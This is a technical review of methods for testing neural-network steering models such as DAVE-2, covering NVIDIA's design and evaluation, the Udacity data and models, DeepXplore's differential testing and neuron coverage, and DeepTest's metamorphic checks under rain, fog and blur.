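# Testing camera-based steering models in self-driving cars for failures under image changes

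## How DAVE-2 steers from camera images, and why testing it is hard

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps sensor input directly to driving commands, without the separately designed perception and planning stages of a conventional self-driving system. A steering model is a simple end-to-end model that takes a camera image and outputs a steering command. The best-known example is DAVE-2, which the chip maker NVIDIA presented in 2016 and which researchers still use as a standard test subject. Such a network learns from recorded driving, so it has no written rules that engineers could check for mistakes, as they would with ordinary program code. One common way to test it is to make a controlled change to a camera image, called an image perturbation, and see how this affects the steering. Testers might darken or blur the image, add fog, or tilt it a few degrees.

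The idea of steering a car with a neural network predates NVIDIA's project. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) credit Dean Pomerleau's 1989 ALVINN, a tiny network by present standards, with showing that this could work on public roads. The name DAVE comes from a later project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a radio-controlled model car learned to drive through a junk-filled alley. In complex surroundings it crashed about every 20 metres. With DAVE-2, NVIDIA tried to do much better by using a full-size car, more data and a convolutional network, the type that by then dominated image recognition.

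### From three cameras to one steering command

NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windshield and recorded their video together with the driver's steering, which it read from the car's internal data network. By late March 2016 it had about 72 hours of driving, mostly from central New Jersey, by day and night, in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather. To teach DAVE-2 to follow lanes, NVIDIA kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. It sampled the video at 10 frames per second, because frames closer together are nearly identical, and included a higher share of curves so that DAVE-2 would not favour driving straight.

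The network predicts 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The radius describes the bend and does not depend on the geometry of a particular car. The network predicts 1/r instead of r because a car driving straight has an infinite radius, which no network can output. 1/r passes smoothly through zero, from negative values for left turns to positive values for right turns. For a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres, 1/r is 0.02.

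The network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The first layer normalises the image and does not change during training. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out features: three use 5×5 filters that move two pixels at a time, and two use 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time. Three fully connected layers then turn the result into a single number, the steering command. The designers meant the convolutional layers to find the road and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but they conceded that the two jobs cannot be cleanly separated. This makes testing harder because the network has no intermediate output, such as a detected lane, for a tester to check.

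Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the recorded steering value y and the predicted value ŷ over n images:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, but the MSE is still an average. A model that is off by 0.01 on 999 images and by 0.5 on one image has an MSE of only 0.00035. Many studies report the square root of the MSE (RMSE), which has the same unit as the steering value. The two are sometimes mixed up in this literature.

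Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car that has drifted and needs to get back, so a network trained on them alone would slowly wander off the road. NVIDIA therefore used images from the left and right cameras as views from an off-centre car, and simulated other shifts and all rotations by warping the image from the nearest camera. The warp treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles and trees but did little harm in training. The team replaced the steering label of each shifted or rotated image with the command that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. After training, the network steers from the centre camera alone, at 30 frames per second.

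### NVIDIA's own evaluation

Before any road test, the team ran each network in a simulator made from recorded video. They first marked the lane centre in each frame by hand, since human drivers do not always keep to the middle. The simulator passes the first frame to the network, then uses the network's steering command and a model of the car's motion to calculate where the car would be. It warps the next recorded frame to look roughly as it would from that position, and repeats the process. When the simulated car is more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts one human intervention and puts the car back. The test routes totalled about three hours and 100 miles of driving.

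Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds: the driver takes over, re-centres the car and switches self-steering back on. From this they computed a score:

autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

In the DAVE-2 worked example, 10 interventions in 600 seconds give 90% autonomy. That percentage makes the driving sound better than it is, because a human has to intervene once a minute on average.

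On the road, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. It was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the simulation assumes, that is about one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without any intervention. These results were good evidence that the approach could work, which was the question in 2016, but they are weak evidence of reliability because 10 miles is a short distance and the team did not break the 98% down by weather or light. The team acknowledged that they still needed to improve robustness and find methods to verify it.

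### Where the design stands in 2026

Commercial end-to-end driving systems are now quite different from DAVE-2. *物理AI重塑智驾*, a Chinese column by 巨潮WAVE (2026), reports that Tesla moved perception, decisions and control into a single network with version 12 of its FSD software in March 2024, removing some 300,000 lines of hand-written code. It also reports that single-network systems spread through Chinese production cars mainly in 2025 and 2026. US regulators have been investigating Tesla's system over its behaviour in poor visibility.

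NVIDIA's current models are called Alpamayo. They are vision-language-action models, which work through a traffic situation step by step, partly in language, before choosing an action. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) named the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car to get them, as driver assistance. According to a Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), the August 2026 version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, which NVIDIA compresses to about 2 billion for use in a vehicle. Even the compressed model is about 8,000 times the size of DAVE-2. It outputs a planned path, while DAVE-2 outputs one steering value. A conventional driving stack computes a second path alongside Alpamayo's, and an arbitration layer chooses between the two in real time, whereas DAVE-2 as published has no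 second system to check its steering.

Researchers keep testing the small model in large part because few other public steering models are usable. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, looked for public models beyond the three they tested, and found that the others were either much less accurate or would not run with their simulator. Researchers have also built tools that work with DAVE-2. *Cam2Sim* (2026), a system that rebuilds recorded drives inside the open-source driving simulator CARLA, currently supports a DAVE-2 model for closed-loop driving. A small network also takes little computing to train for a particular car and street. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained one with five convolutional and three fully connected layers on 292,000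 image-command pairs and used it to steer a full-size Volkswagen Passat.

Mathematical verification requires a small network. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) wanted to compute guaranteed limits on how far the steering can move under a whole range of fog or darkness. This calculation takes more compute as the network grows, so they trained a DAVE-2-type "teacher" of about 107,000 neurons, trained smaller "student" networks to imitate it, and verified only the students, the smallest of which had 5,152 neurons.

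This is sensible for research, but it limits what we can conclude from the results about cars on sale. A failure rate measured on a network with 250,000 parameters is not an estimate for a system with 2 billion parameters and a second planner running alongside it. The testing methods are more likely to apply to those cars than the measured failure rates are.

### What counts as a wrong steering angle

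Testing requires a rule for deciding whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. This rule is easy to state for a sorting program, but no specification lists the right steering angle for every possible image. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, argue that writing such a specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. There is also no single right angle for each image, because a car can safely take the same bend in slightly different ways.

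The obvious substitute is the human driver's steering at that moment, which is usable but noisy. In the recordings that Ul Haq and colleagues examined, the driver's steering fluctuates even on straight road. Human steering data also exist only for recorded images, and a tester who wants to know about rain on a particular bend may have footage of that bend only in sunshine. Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing several models on the same image, or by using a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output may change when the input changes in a known way. For example, adding light fog should leave the steering roughly unchanged.

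DAVE-2's training shows why such rules need care. NVIDIA trained the network to treat a view shifted sideways as a sign that the car is off centre and to steer back. A tester who shifts an image sideways and expects unchanged steering is therefore expecting the network to ignore something it was trained to correct. "Rotation" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In NVIDIA's training, it meant that the car was pointing away from the direction of the road, which calls for a correction. In most later tests, it means tilting the flat image about its centre, as if the camera had come loose, and the steering should stay about the same as long as the tilt is small. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the correct output is hard to determine at 30 degrees.

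### Kinds of image perturbation

Most studies draw on the same stock of perturbations. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026), in *PerturbationDrive*, sort 38 of them into eight families.

| Family | Examples | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, JPEG artefacts | Sensor and compression faults |
| Blur and focus | Defocus, motion blur, zoom blur | Bad focus, movement |
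| Weather | Fog, snow, frosted glass, brightness, contrast | Weather and light |
| Distortion | Elastic warping, pixelation, sharpening | Mostly no specific road condition |
| Affine transformation | Shift, scaling, shear, rotation | A moved or tilted camera |
| Graphic patterns | Splatter, dotted lines, black rectangles | Dirt or a blocked lens, loosely |
| Colour and tone | Greyscale, false colour, white balance | Camera settings, in part |
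| Generative | Restyling by another neural network | A different scene or season |

These are static changes to single frames. The same tool can also add rain, smoke or glare that moves from frame to frame. It can limit a perturbation to the pixels the network relies on most.

Some image perturbations are unsuitable for testing steering models. In an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) started with 38 types from the literature and kept 32. They dropped rotation, shear and reflection because even a human may be unable to tell how to drive from the resulting image, and dropped the generative family because it often produced unrealistic scenes. To set the severity, or strength, of each perturbation, they increased the effect until they could no longer make out the scene, went back one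 step, and divided the range below that into five equal levels. This method is practical, but it gives level 3 fog and level 3 blur no common physical scale. Each level is a fraction of the way to the point where a human can no longer make out the scene, and a fog level does not translate into metres of visibility.

### Offline and closed-loop testing

A tester can apply these perturbations in two settings. In offline testing, the model receives the same recorded images regardless of its outputs, which the tester compares with a reference. In closed-loop testing, the model's commands move a simulated or real car and so determine the next image. Offline testing is faster and cheaper, so most early studies used it.

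A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on the choice. From a standard simplified model of a car's motion, Ghalan and colleagues derive the sideways drift y that a constant steering error Δδ (in radians) causes at speed v in a car with wheelbase L, if the error lasts T seconds:

y = v² × T² × Δδ / (2L)

Their simulated Tesla Model 3 has a wheelbase of about 3 metres and travels at 20 mph. At that speed, a steering error of 5 degrees that lasts 0.2 seconds, one control step in their set-up, moves the car about 5 centimetres sideways and leaves it pointing 3 degrees off course. The model can correct this in the following frames. If the same error lasts a full second, the car drifts about 1.2 metres, more than the 0.67 metres it had to spare on either side of its lane. Yet five of the 0.2-second errors add the same amount to the mean squared error (MSE) whether they occur in a row or are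 scattered over an hour of driving.

Closed-loop testing also eases the oracle problem, because the tester can check whether the car stayed in its lane without knowing the right steering angle for each image. Testers still have to decide how far the car may drift from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues count a violation at 1.5 metres, NVIDIA intervened at one metre, and Ghalan and colleagues fail any lap that exceeds 0.67 metres.

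Offline tests can therefore overstate or understate the failures seen in closed-loop tests. They overstate them when a large steering error on one image has little effect on the car's path, and understate them when a small bias persists long enough that it may move the car into the next lane.

### The Udacity recordings and the models trained on them

The early studies could not test NVIDIA's trained network on NVIDIA's data because the 72 hours of recordings are not public, as *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017) notes. They instead used recordings from Udacity, an online education company that had started an open-source self-driving car project in 2016. According to *Deep Steering* (2017), entrants in the project's second public challenge had to predict the steering wheel angle from camera images, and each frame came with its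 location, time, wheel angle, torque and speed. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) and *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) mistakenly attribute these recordings to NVIDIA, but Udacity (2016) released them from its own project.

The set is small, with five training recordings that Du and colleagues list as 221, 791, 99, 212 and 371 seconds long, about 28 minutes in total. Some papers give a figure of 101,396 training images, which counts all three cameras; one camera accounts for about 33,800. The test set has 5,614 images, less than five minutes of driving at 20 frames per second, and Ul Haq and colleagues found only sunny weather in it. The descriptions of the training recordings mention direct sunlight, shadows and traffic, but no rain, fog or snow. The steering values run from −1 to 1, but their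 unit is uncertain. Tian and colleagues took 1 to mean 25 degrees, and Ul Haq and colleagues adopted that reading after finding no documentation.

Three entries from the challenge became regular test subjects:

- Rambo, in second place, merges three convolutional networks, two of them modelled on NVIDIA's design. Its input is the difference between consecutive frames, so it responds to what has changed in the view.
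- Chauffeur, in third place, extracts features from each image with a convolutional network and passes those of the last 100 frames to a recurrent network, one with a memory for sequences.
- Epoch, in sixth place, is a single convolutional network. Its trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained it again from its makers' instructions. Those makers had used small rotations and random brightness changes in training, which are also standard test perturbations.

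Udacity ranked the entries by root mean squared error (RMSE). The winner, Komanda, scored 0.051, Rambo 0.056 and Chauffeur 0.058. If one unit is 25 degrees, these are errors of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 degrees. DAVE-2 did worse, scoring 0.13, when Oinar and Kim trained it on the data. The DeepTest paper lists Rambo's and Chauffeur's scores, rounded to 0.06, as mean squared error (MSE), but they are RMSE values. An MSE of 0.06 would mean an RMSE of about 0.24, several times worse than what the two models scored.

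The other shared test subjects are three versions of DAVE-2 that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained on the Udacity images for *DeepXplore*. DAVE-orig copies NVIDIA's architecture. DAVE-norminit leaves out the first normalisation layer and normalises the random starting weights instead. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers and adds dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to discourage memorising. All three share DAVE-2's general structure, but they were trained on under half an hour of driving, apparently in fair weather, while NVIDIA's network was trained on 72 hours in all weathers. When one of them fails on a darkened image, the cause may be the architecture or the training data, so NVIDIA's own network would not necessarily have made the same error.

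Pei and colleagues report accuracies of 99.91%, 99.94% and 99.96% for the three models. Because steering is a continuous value, these figures are 1 minus the MSE rather than the share of correct answers. Du and colleagues trained the same NVIDIA architecture with overly heavy image distortion and got an RMSE of 0.19, which they describe as hardly better than predicting zero for every image. On the 1 − MSE scale, that model has an accuracy of 96%. An accuracy of 99.91% corresponds to an RMSE of 0.03, well below the score that won the challenge. Something in the steering scale or the test procedure must differ, so the DeepXplore accuracies cannot be compared with the challenge results.

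## DeepXplore: comparing three versions of DAVE-2 with one another

Without an oracle, a tester can take several models that do the same job and look for images on which they disagree. If two steering models turn left on an image and another turns right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct angle. Software engineers call this differential testing. They had long used it on C compilers, PDF viewers and the code that checks website certificates when Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017.

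Their tool, DeepXplore, also creates the images that make the models disagree. It starts from a seed image on which the models agree and changes it step by step until one model's output differs from the others'. The team tested it on 15 networks in five areas: handwritten digits, everyday photographs, malicious PDF files, malicious Android apps and driving. The driving networks were the three DAVE-2 variants trained on the Udacity recordings.

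### How the search works

DeepXplore needs access to the inside of each network, because it relies on gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel, how much an output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but it keeps the image fixed and adjusts the network's parameters. DeepXplore keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image:

1. It takes a seed image that all the models treat alike, and picks one model at random to push away from the others.
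2. It picks a neuron in each model that no test image has activated so far.
3. It computes the gradient of a joint objective, which rewards both disagreement and the activation of those neurons.
4. It modifies the gradient so that the change to the image stays plausible, then takes one step in that direction.
5. If the chosen model now disagrees with the others, it saves the image and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it repeats from step 2.

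For an image x, the joint objective is:

objective(x) = Σ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × fₙ(x)

Here c is the class that all models assigned to the seed, such as "car", and F(x)[c] is the probability that a model gives to that class. The sum covers every model except the chosen one, j, and keeps those models at their original answer, while the λ₁ term pushes model j away from it. In the last term, fₙ(x) is the output of an unused neuron, so the term is larger for images that activate it. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on disagreement and on activating new neurons. For the driving networks, DeepXplore used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, giving disagreement more weight. It typically took about half a second on a laptop to find a first disagreement between these networks.

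### Disagreement between steering angles

This formula assumes a classifier, but DAVE-2 outputs a single number, so there is no class c or probability to lower. The obvious adaptation is to replace the probability with the steering value, which pushes model j's steering in one direction and the other models' steering in the opposite direction. The paper does not explicitly describe this adaptation, and it gives no minimum difference in degrees that counts as a disagreement. In all its driving examples, one model turns left while another turns right.

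Taken literally, a left-versus-right rule works badly for steering angles near zero. It counts 0.2 degrees left and 0.2 degrees right as a disagreement, although no passenger would notice the difference, yet it counts 3 degrees left and 20 degrees left as agreement. On a straight road, all three models should output angles close to zero, so a tiny change to the image could be enough to change the direction of one of them.

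Other researchers have used explicit numbers to decide when two steering outputs differ. Fridman (2019), in *Arguing Machines*, runs a second steering system alongside the first and calls on a human supervisor when the two differ by more than a fixed threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, divide the steering range into 25 classes of 2 degrees each. Classes make the classifier formulas usable, but they put 0.9 and 1.1 degrees in different classes even though those angles are closer together than −0.9 and 0.9, which share a class. A threshold on the difference seems the best of these rules, since the size of the difference is what matters for the car's steering.

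### Three ways to change the image

Without limits, following the gradient would scatter odd-coloured noise over the picture. Pei and colleagues therefore restrict each step to one of three changes:

- **Lighting.** Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. The gradient only decides the direction, depending on whether its average over the image is positive.
- **One rectangle.** Only the pixels inside a small rectangle may change, as if something were covering part of the lens.
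- **Many small dark patches.** At each step DeepXplore picks a tiny patch at random and lets its pixels get darker but never brighter, which imitates dirt on the lens.

Of these, the lighting change is the most realistic but also the simplest. Only brightness varies, so a tester could find the same images by trying every brightness level in turn. The gradient is more useful for the rectangle, where it changes each pixel separately. The resulting pattern can be so finely tuned that a real leaf or sticker would be unlikely to match it.

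The constraints limit the type of change but not its total size. The published algorithm keeps changing the image until the models disagree, and it has no rule for stopping when a person could no longer see the road. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the public versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that many of the resulting driving images were completely white. Disagreement on these images is useless for testing steering because they show no road to follow.

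### What the driving tests found

The team ran DeepXplore on 2,000 randomly chosen seed images for each model. DeepXplore found 1,720 difference-inducing images for DAVE-orig, 1,866 for DAVE-norminit and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout, or 86% to 97% of the number of seeds. These counts come from the lighting change alone. The team used the rectangle and the dark patches only to produce example pictures.

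For roughly nine frames in ten, there was some brightness at which the models disagreed. A good score on ordinary footage is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when the light changes. But the search looks for the worst brightness for each frame, while a real camera records whatever light there is, so nine in ten is not a failure rate. DeepXplore also does not report how much darker or brighter the images had become, how many degrees apart the models' steering angles were, or how often the model that disagreed with the other two was the one that was wrong.

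In the best-known example, DAVE-2 steers left on an image of a bend but steers right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash into the guardrail, but they inferred the crash from the steering direction on a single frame, without driving a real or simulated car.

### Errors that all the models share

Differential testing cannot find a mistake that every model makes. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such mistakes to be rare because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. *Paper Summary* (2017), a blog review of DeepXplore, likens the approach to N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions overrides a bug in any one of them. N-version programming also depends on the teams making different mistakes.

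The three driving networks were hardly independent, because they shared a design and training recordings. If reflections on a wet road at night made all three steer too far left by a similar amount, DeepXplore would find no disagreement between them and would not save the image.

An experiment with digit classifiers suggests that DeepXplore needs longer to find disagreements between more similar models. The team compared a small network with near-copies of itself and counted the steps needed to find a first disagreement. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average. With a difference of 100 images it took 616, and with a single image it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. Two networks this similar probably share most of their errors, so when DeepXplore finds no disagreement, it may mean only that the models are alike.

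Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017) raised the problem of situations that no developer had thought to include in training, such as driving on the left or a picture of people painted on a bus. The DeepXplore team agreed that this was a limitation of differential testing. The post also pointed out that images built to fool one network often fool others. The team replied that some of the misbehaviour they saw carried over between models, but much of it did not, and that their method looks for the misbehaviour that does not. This describes DeepXplore fairly, but gaps in the training data are a likely cause of dangerous steering errors, and models trained on the same data have the same gaps.

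Two models can also disagree when neither is wrong. As Foretellix notes, a car can often pass an obstacle on either side, and two good models may pick different sides. Someone then has to decide whether each of the thousands of saved images shows a fault, which is the manual work the method was meant to avoid.

DeepXplore can skip that step by using the majority output as the correct answer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Better Bug Hunts in Self-Driving Car AI Could Save Lives*, the tool retrains the one model that differs to match the others. This worked for digit classifiers, where retraining with 100 added images raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. The team did not report a similar test for steering. With only three closely related models, two could easily be wrong and outvote the third, which would then be retrained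 to make their error.

Models from different companies, trained on different roads, would make a much stronger comparison. But DeepXplore needs each model's internal parameters to compute gradients, and competitors rarely share those.

### Neuron coverage

The last term of the joint objective rests on a separate idea. In ordinary software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, and a bug in a line that no test has run will stay hidden. This measure is useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs all of the code. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that the test images activate:

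neuron coverage = (number of neurons with an output above t for at least one test image) / (total number of neurons)

If an image activates five neurons in a network of eight, coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. (The formula printed in the paper requires a neuron to be active for every test image, but the text makes clear that one image is enough.) Running each driving network on ten random images executed 100% of its code but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of its neurons, with the threshold t set to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

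DeepXplore justifies the measure on the grounds that each neuron detects its own feature. In its example, one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If no test image activates both neurons, the tests will not reveal that the network mistakes a clown's face for a car.

The resulting percentage depends heavily on the threshold t and on what counts as a neuron. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the same DAVE-2 network on the same unmodified images at different thresholds and got a coverage of 78% at t = 0, 13% at 0.2 and 0.7% at 0.75. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in DAVE-orig, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 in what should be the same network. The smaller figure is consistent with counting each of the 236 convolutional filters as one neuron, while the larger one presumably counts a filter again at every position in the image.

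This matters for one of DeepXplore's main results, reaching 100% coverage of the driving networks in about 10 to 12 seconds from 12 seed images. DeepXplore excluded the fully connected layers from that figure because some of their neurons are very hard to activate. On the smaller count, the 100% therefore covers only 236 of DAVE-orig's 1,560 neurons, or about 15%.

### Whether coverage helps to find faults

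Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term on handwritten digits by running the search with and without it three times from 2,000 seeds. With the term, DeepXplore found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements, but the images were more diverse, measured as the average pixel difference between a generated image and its seed. The team considers this a good trade, rightly noting that a tester can produce any number of near-identical failures from one root cause. However, a larger pixel difference means only that the search changed the image more, and does not show that the images exposed more kinds of fault.

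Two papers from 2019 questioned neuron coverage as a measure of testing. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments in which about 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and they kept finding misbehaviour after coverage was complete. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues argue that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that ran with it, as it does in DeepXplore.

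Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most detailed test that includes steering models. They modified two standard attack algorithms, which compute pixel changes designed to make a network err, by adding a term that spreads activity over more neurons. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, including DAVE-orig and DAVE-norminit. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage fooled the networks more often. Of the 64 possible correlations (eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds), 33 were negative and only two were strong and positive, both for the same digit classifier.

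For the two steering models, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Eight of the 12 that could be computed were negative, most of them weakly. Coverage also tended to rise as the images became less natural. In one setting for DAVE-2, coverage had a correlation of 0.97 with a standard measure of how far images depart from real ones.

This design puts coverage at a disadvantage, because an algorithm that has to spread neuron activity as well as fool the network will probably be worse at fooling it. Average attack success fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on the added term increased. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimizing for coverage reduces the number of faults found, but weaker evidence that a high-coverage test set assembled in some other way would be poor.

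Studies that select test sets instead of optimising them fill that gap, though for image classifiers rather than steering models. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found no moderate or strong positive correlation between five coverage measures and the share of adversarial images in a test set. It also tested a more elaborate measure, which tracks how neurons affect one another, on 200 sets of 1,000 images and found a correlation of −0.54. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron coverage and several refinements with the number of faults that selected subsets of images revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Because these studies agree despite their different designs, the case against plain neuron coverage looks strong.

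The reason for this may be structural. Harel-Canada and colleagues point to visualisation research in which a single neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars, so a neuron often doesn't represent just one feature. Even if each neuron did, one image with both a vehicle and a stop sign would cover the neurons for both, and the tester would never have to show the network a stop sign on an empty road.

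Some researchers still defend coverage, and even Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call it useless. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that a coverage-guided tool was less effective than a plain gradient attack. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) re-examined that work and found that retraining on the gradient attack's images did not repair the faults that coverage-guided tools had exposed. Those tools apparently reach some failures that the stronger attack misses, which is a reason to use both.

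Others have tried to count only the neurons that matter. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, weigh neurons by their importance to the network's decisions. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests covering more "critical pathways" fail significantly more often in every model it tried. This helps locate a known fault, but it is less useful for judging whether a test set is complete, because the method uses test failures to identify suspicious neurons. The argument continues in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), which critically reviews another refinement that measures coverage layer by layer.

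None of these refinements deals with situations missing from the training data. A network that never learned to handle an unprotected left turn may have no neuron for it, so its coverage can reach 100% without such a turn in the test set. Foretellix raised this point, and Pei and colleagues accepted it. Foretellix recommends a method from chip and software verification, in which engineers list the situations a system must handle and check that the tests include each one. For a car, the list might contain a left turn, a left turn with oncoming traffic and a left turn in rain. Writing the list takes far more human effort than counting neurons, but it can expose omissions that neuron coverage cannot.

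## DeepTest: checking that rain, fog and blur do not change the steering

DeepTest needs only one steering model, because it compares the model's steering before and after a change to the image, whereas DeepXplore needs several models that do the same job. Overlapping teams presented the two methods in 2017. DeepTest relies on a metamorphic relation, an idea that software testers have used since the late 1990s. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of x but does know that x and x + 2π have the same sine, so the program has a bug if it gives different answers for the two.

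The equivalent for driving is that a good model should steer around a bend at nearly the same angle in rain as in dry weather, because the bend has not changed. Tian and colleagues apply this relation to changes in light and weather, to blur, and to small shifts and tilts of the image. They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three models entered in the Udacity challenge.

### Nine transformations and a search for combinations

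DeepTest changes images in nine ways. Seven are simple operations with ten settings each, and the other two are weather effects made with Photoshop filters.

| Transformation | Effect on the image | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds a constant to every pixel | 10 to 100, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel by a constant | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours | Ten variants of four filters |
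| Translation | Shifts the image sideways and vertically | 10 to 100 pixels |
| Rotation | Tilts the image | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Horizontal shear | Slants the image | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Scaling | Enlarges the image | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Fog | Photoshop effect | Strength not stated |
| Rain | Photoshop effect | Strength not stated |

The brightness settings only make images brighter, so these tests do not cover dusk or tunnels. Scaling barely tests Chauffeur and Rambo, two of the three models. In the released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the scaling function enlarges the whole picture without cropping it. Chauffeur's script then shrinks every picture to 320 × 240 pixels, which undoes the enlargement, and Rambo's script also loads its images at a fixed size. Epoch's script cuts off the top 200 rows of pixels before resizing, so an enlarged picture keeps more of its sky. This is consistent with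 DeepTest's results, which show ten scaling errors for Epoch and none for the other two models.

DeepTest can also combine transformations. Trying every combination would take too long, so it uses a greedy search, which keeps whatever helps and builds on it:

1. It takes a seed image and applies two random transformations with random settings.
2. If the new image activates neurons that no earlier image has activated, DeepTest keeps it and continues from there.
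3. It puts the two successful transformations in a queue and tries them again before picking new ones.
4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it goes back to an earlier image.

From 100 seed images, the search produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. The released Chauffeur script differs slightly from the published method. It discards the first transformation by returning to the starting image before applying the second, so transformations combine only over several rounds of the search.

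### The tolerance rule and the filter

A rule that demanded exactly the same steering would report many harmless differences, while a very loose rule would miss real errors. Tian and colleagues base their compromise on how accurate the model is on ordinary images. A changed image passes if

(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE on the unchanged images

Here yᵢ is the human driver's steering for seed image i, ŷᵢ is the model's output on the changed version, and λ is a number the tester chooses. DeepTest counts each violation as one erroneous behaviour.

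This rule compares the model's steering with the human driver's instead of with the model's own output on the seed image. An image can therefore fail even if the change had no effect, because the model was already wrong about the seed. If the model's errors followed a normal distribution, about one unchanged image in 40 would fail at λ = 5. DeepTest does not report how many unchanged images fail, so the results have no baseline.

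Some changes also alter the correct answer, as a large rotation may do. To exclude these, DeepTest counts a simple transformation at a given setting only if

|MSE on the changed images − MSE on the unchanged images| ≤ ε

DeepTest tries values of ε from 0.01 to 0.05 and uses 0.03 for its main results. The filter treats a large rise in error as a sign that the correct steering answer has changed. But the error also rises when the model fails to handle the altered image, which is the kind of failure the test is supposed to find. If extra brightness ruined a model's steering on most images, the filter would remove that brightness setting from the results.

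Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog or rain, since these should leave the correct steering unchanged. Fog raised Epoch's listed error from 0.10 to 0.18, so a filter using the same measure would have excluded fog for Epoch at every value of ε they tried. They also did not filter the combinations in their search, because an image with several changes has no single transformation to exclude. The search can include rotations of up to 30 degrees, so some of its reported errors may be cases where the correct steering angle changed.

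### The tolerance in degrees

DeepTest lists an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur and takes one steering unit to be 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the largest squared error that passes is 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, which gives a tolerance of 0.55 units, or about 13.7 degrees. If 0.06 is really an RMSE, the MSE is 0.06² = 0.0036, the squared error limit is 0.018, and the tolerance is about 3.4 degrees.

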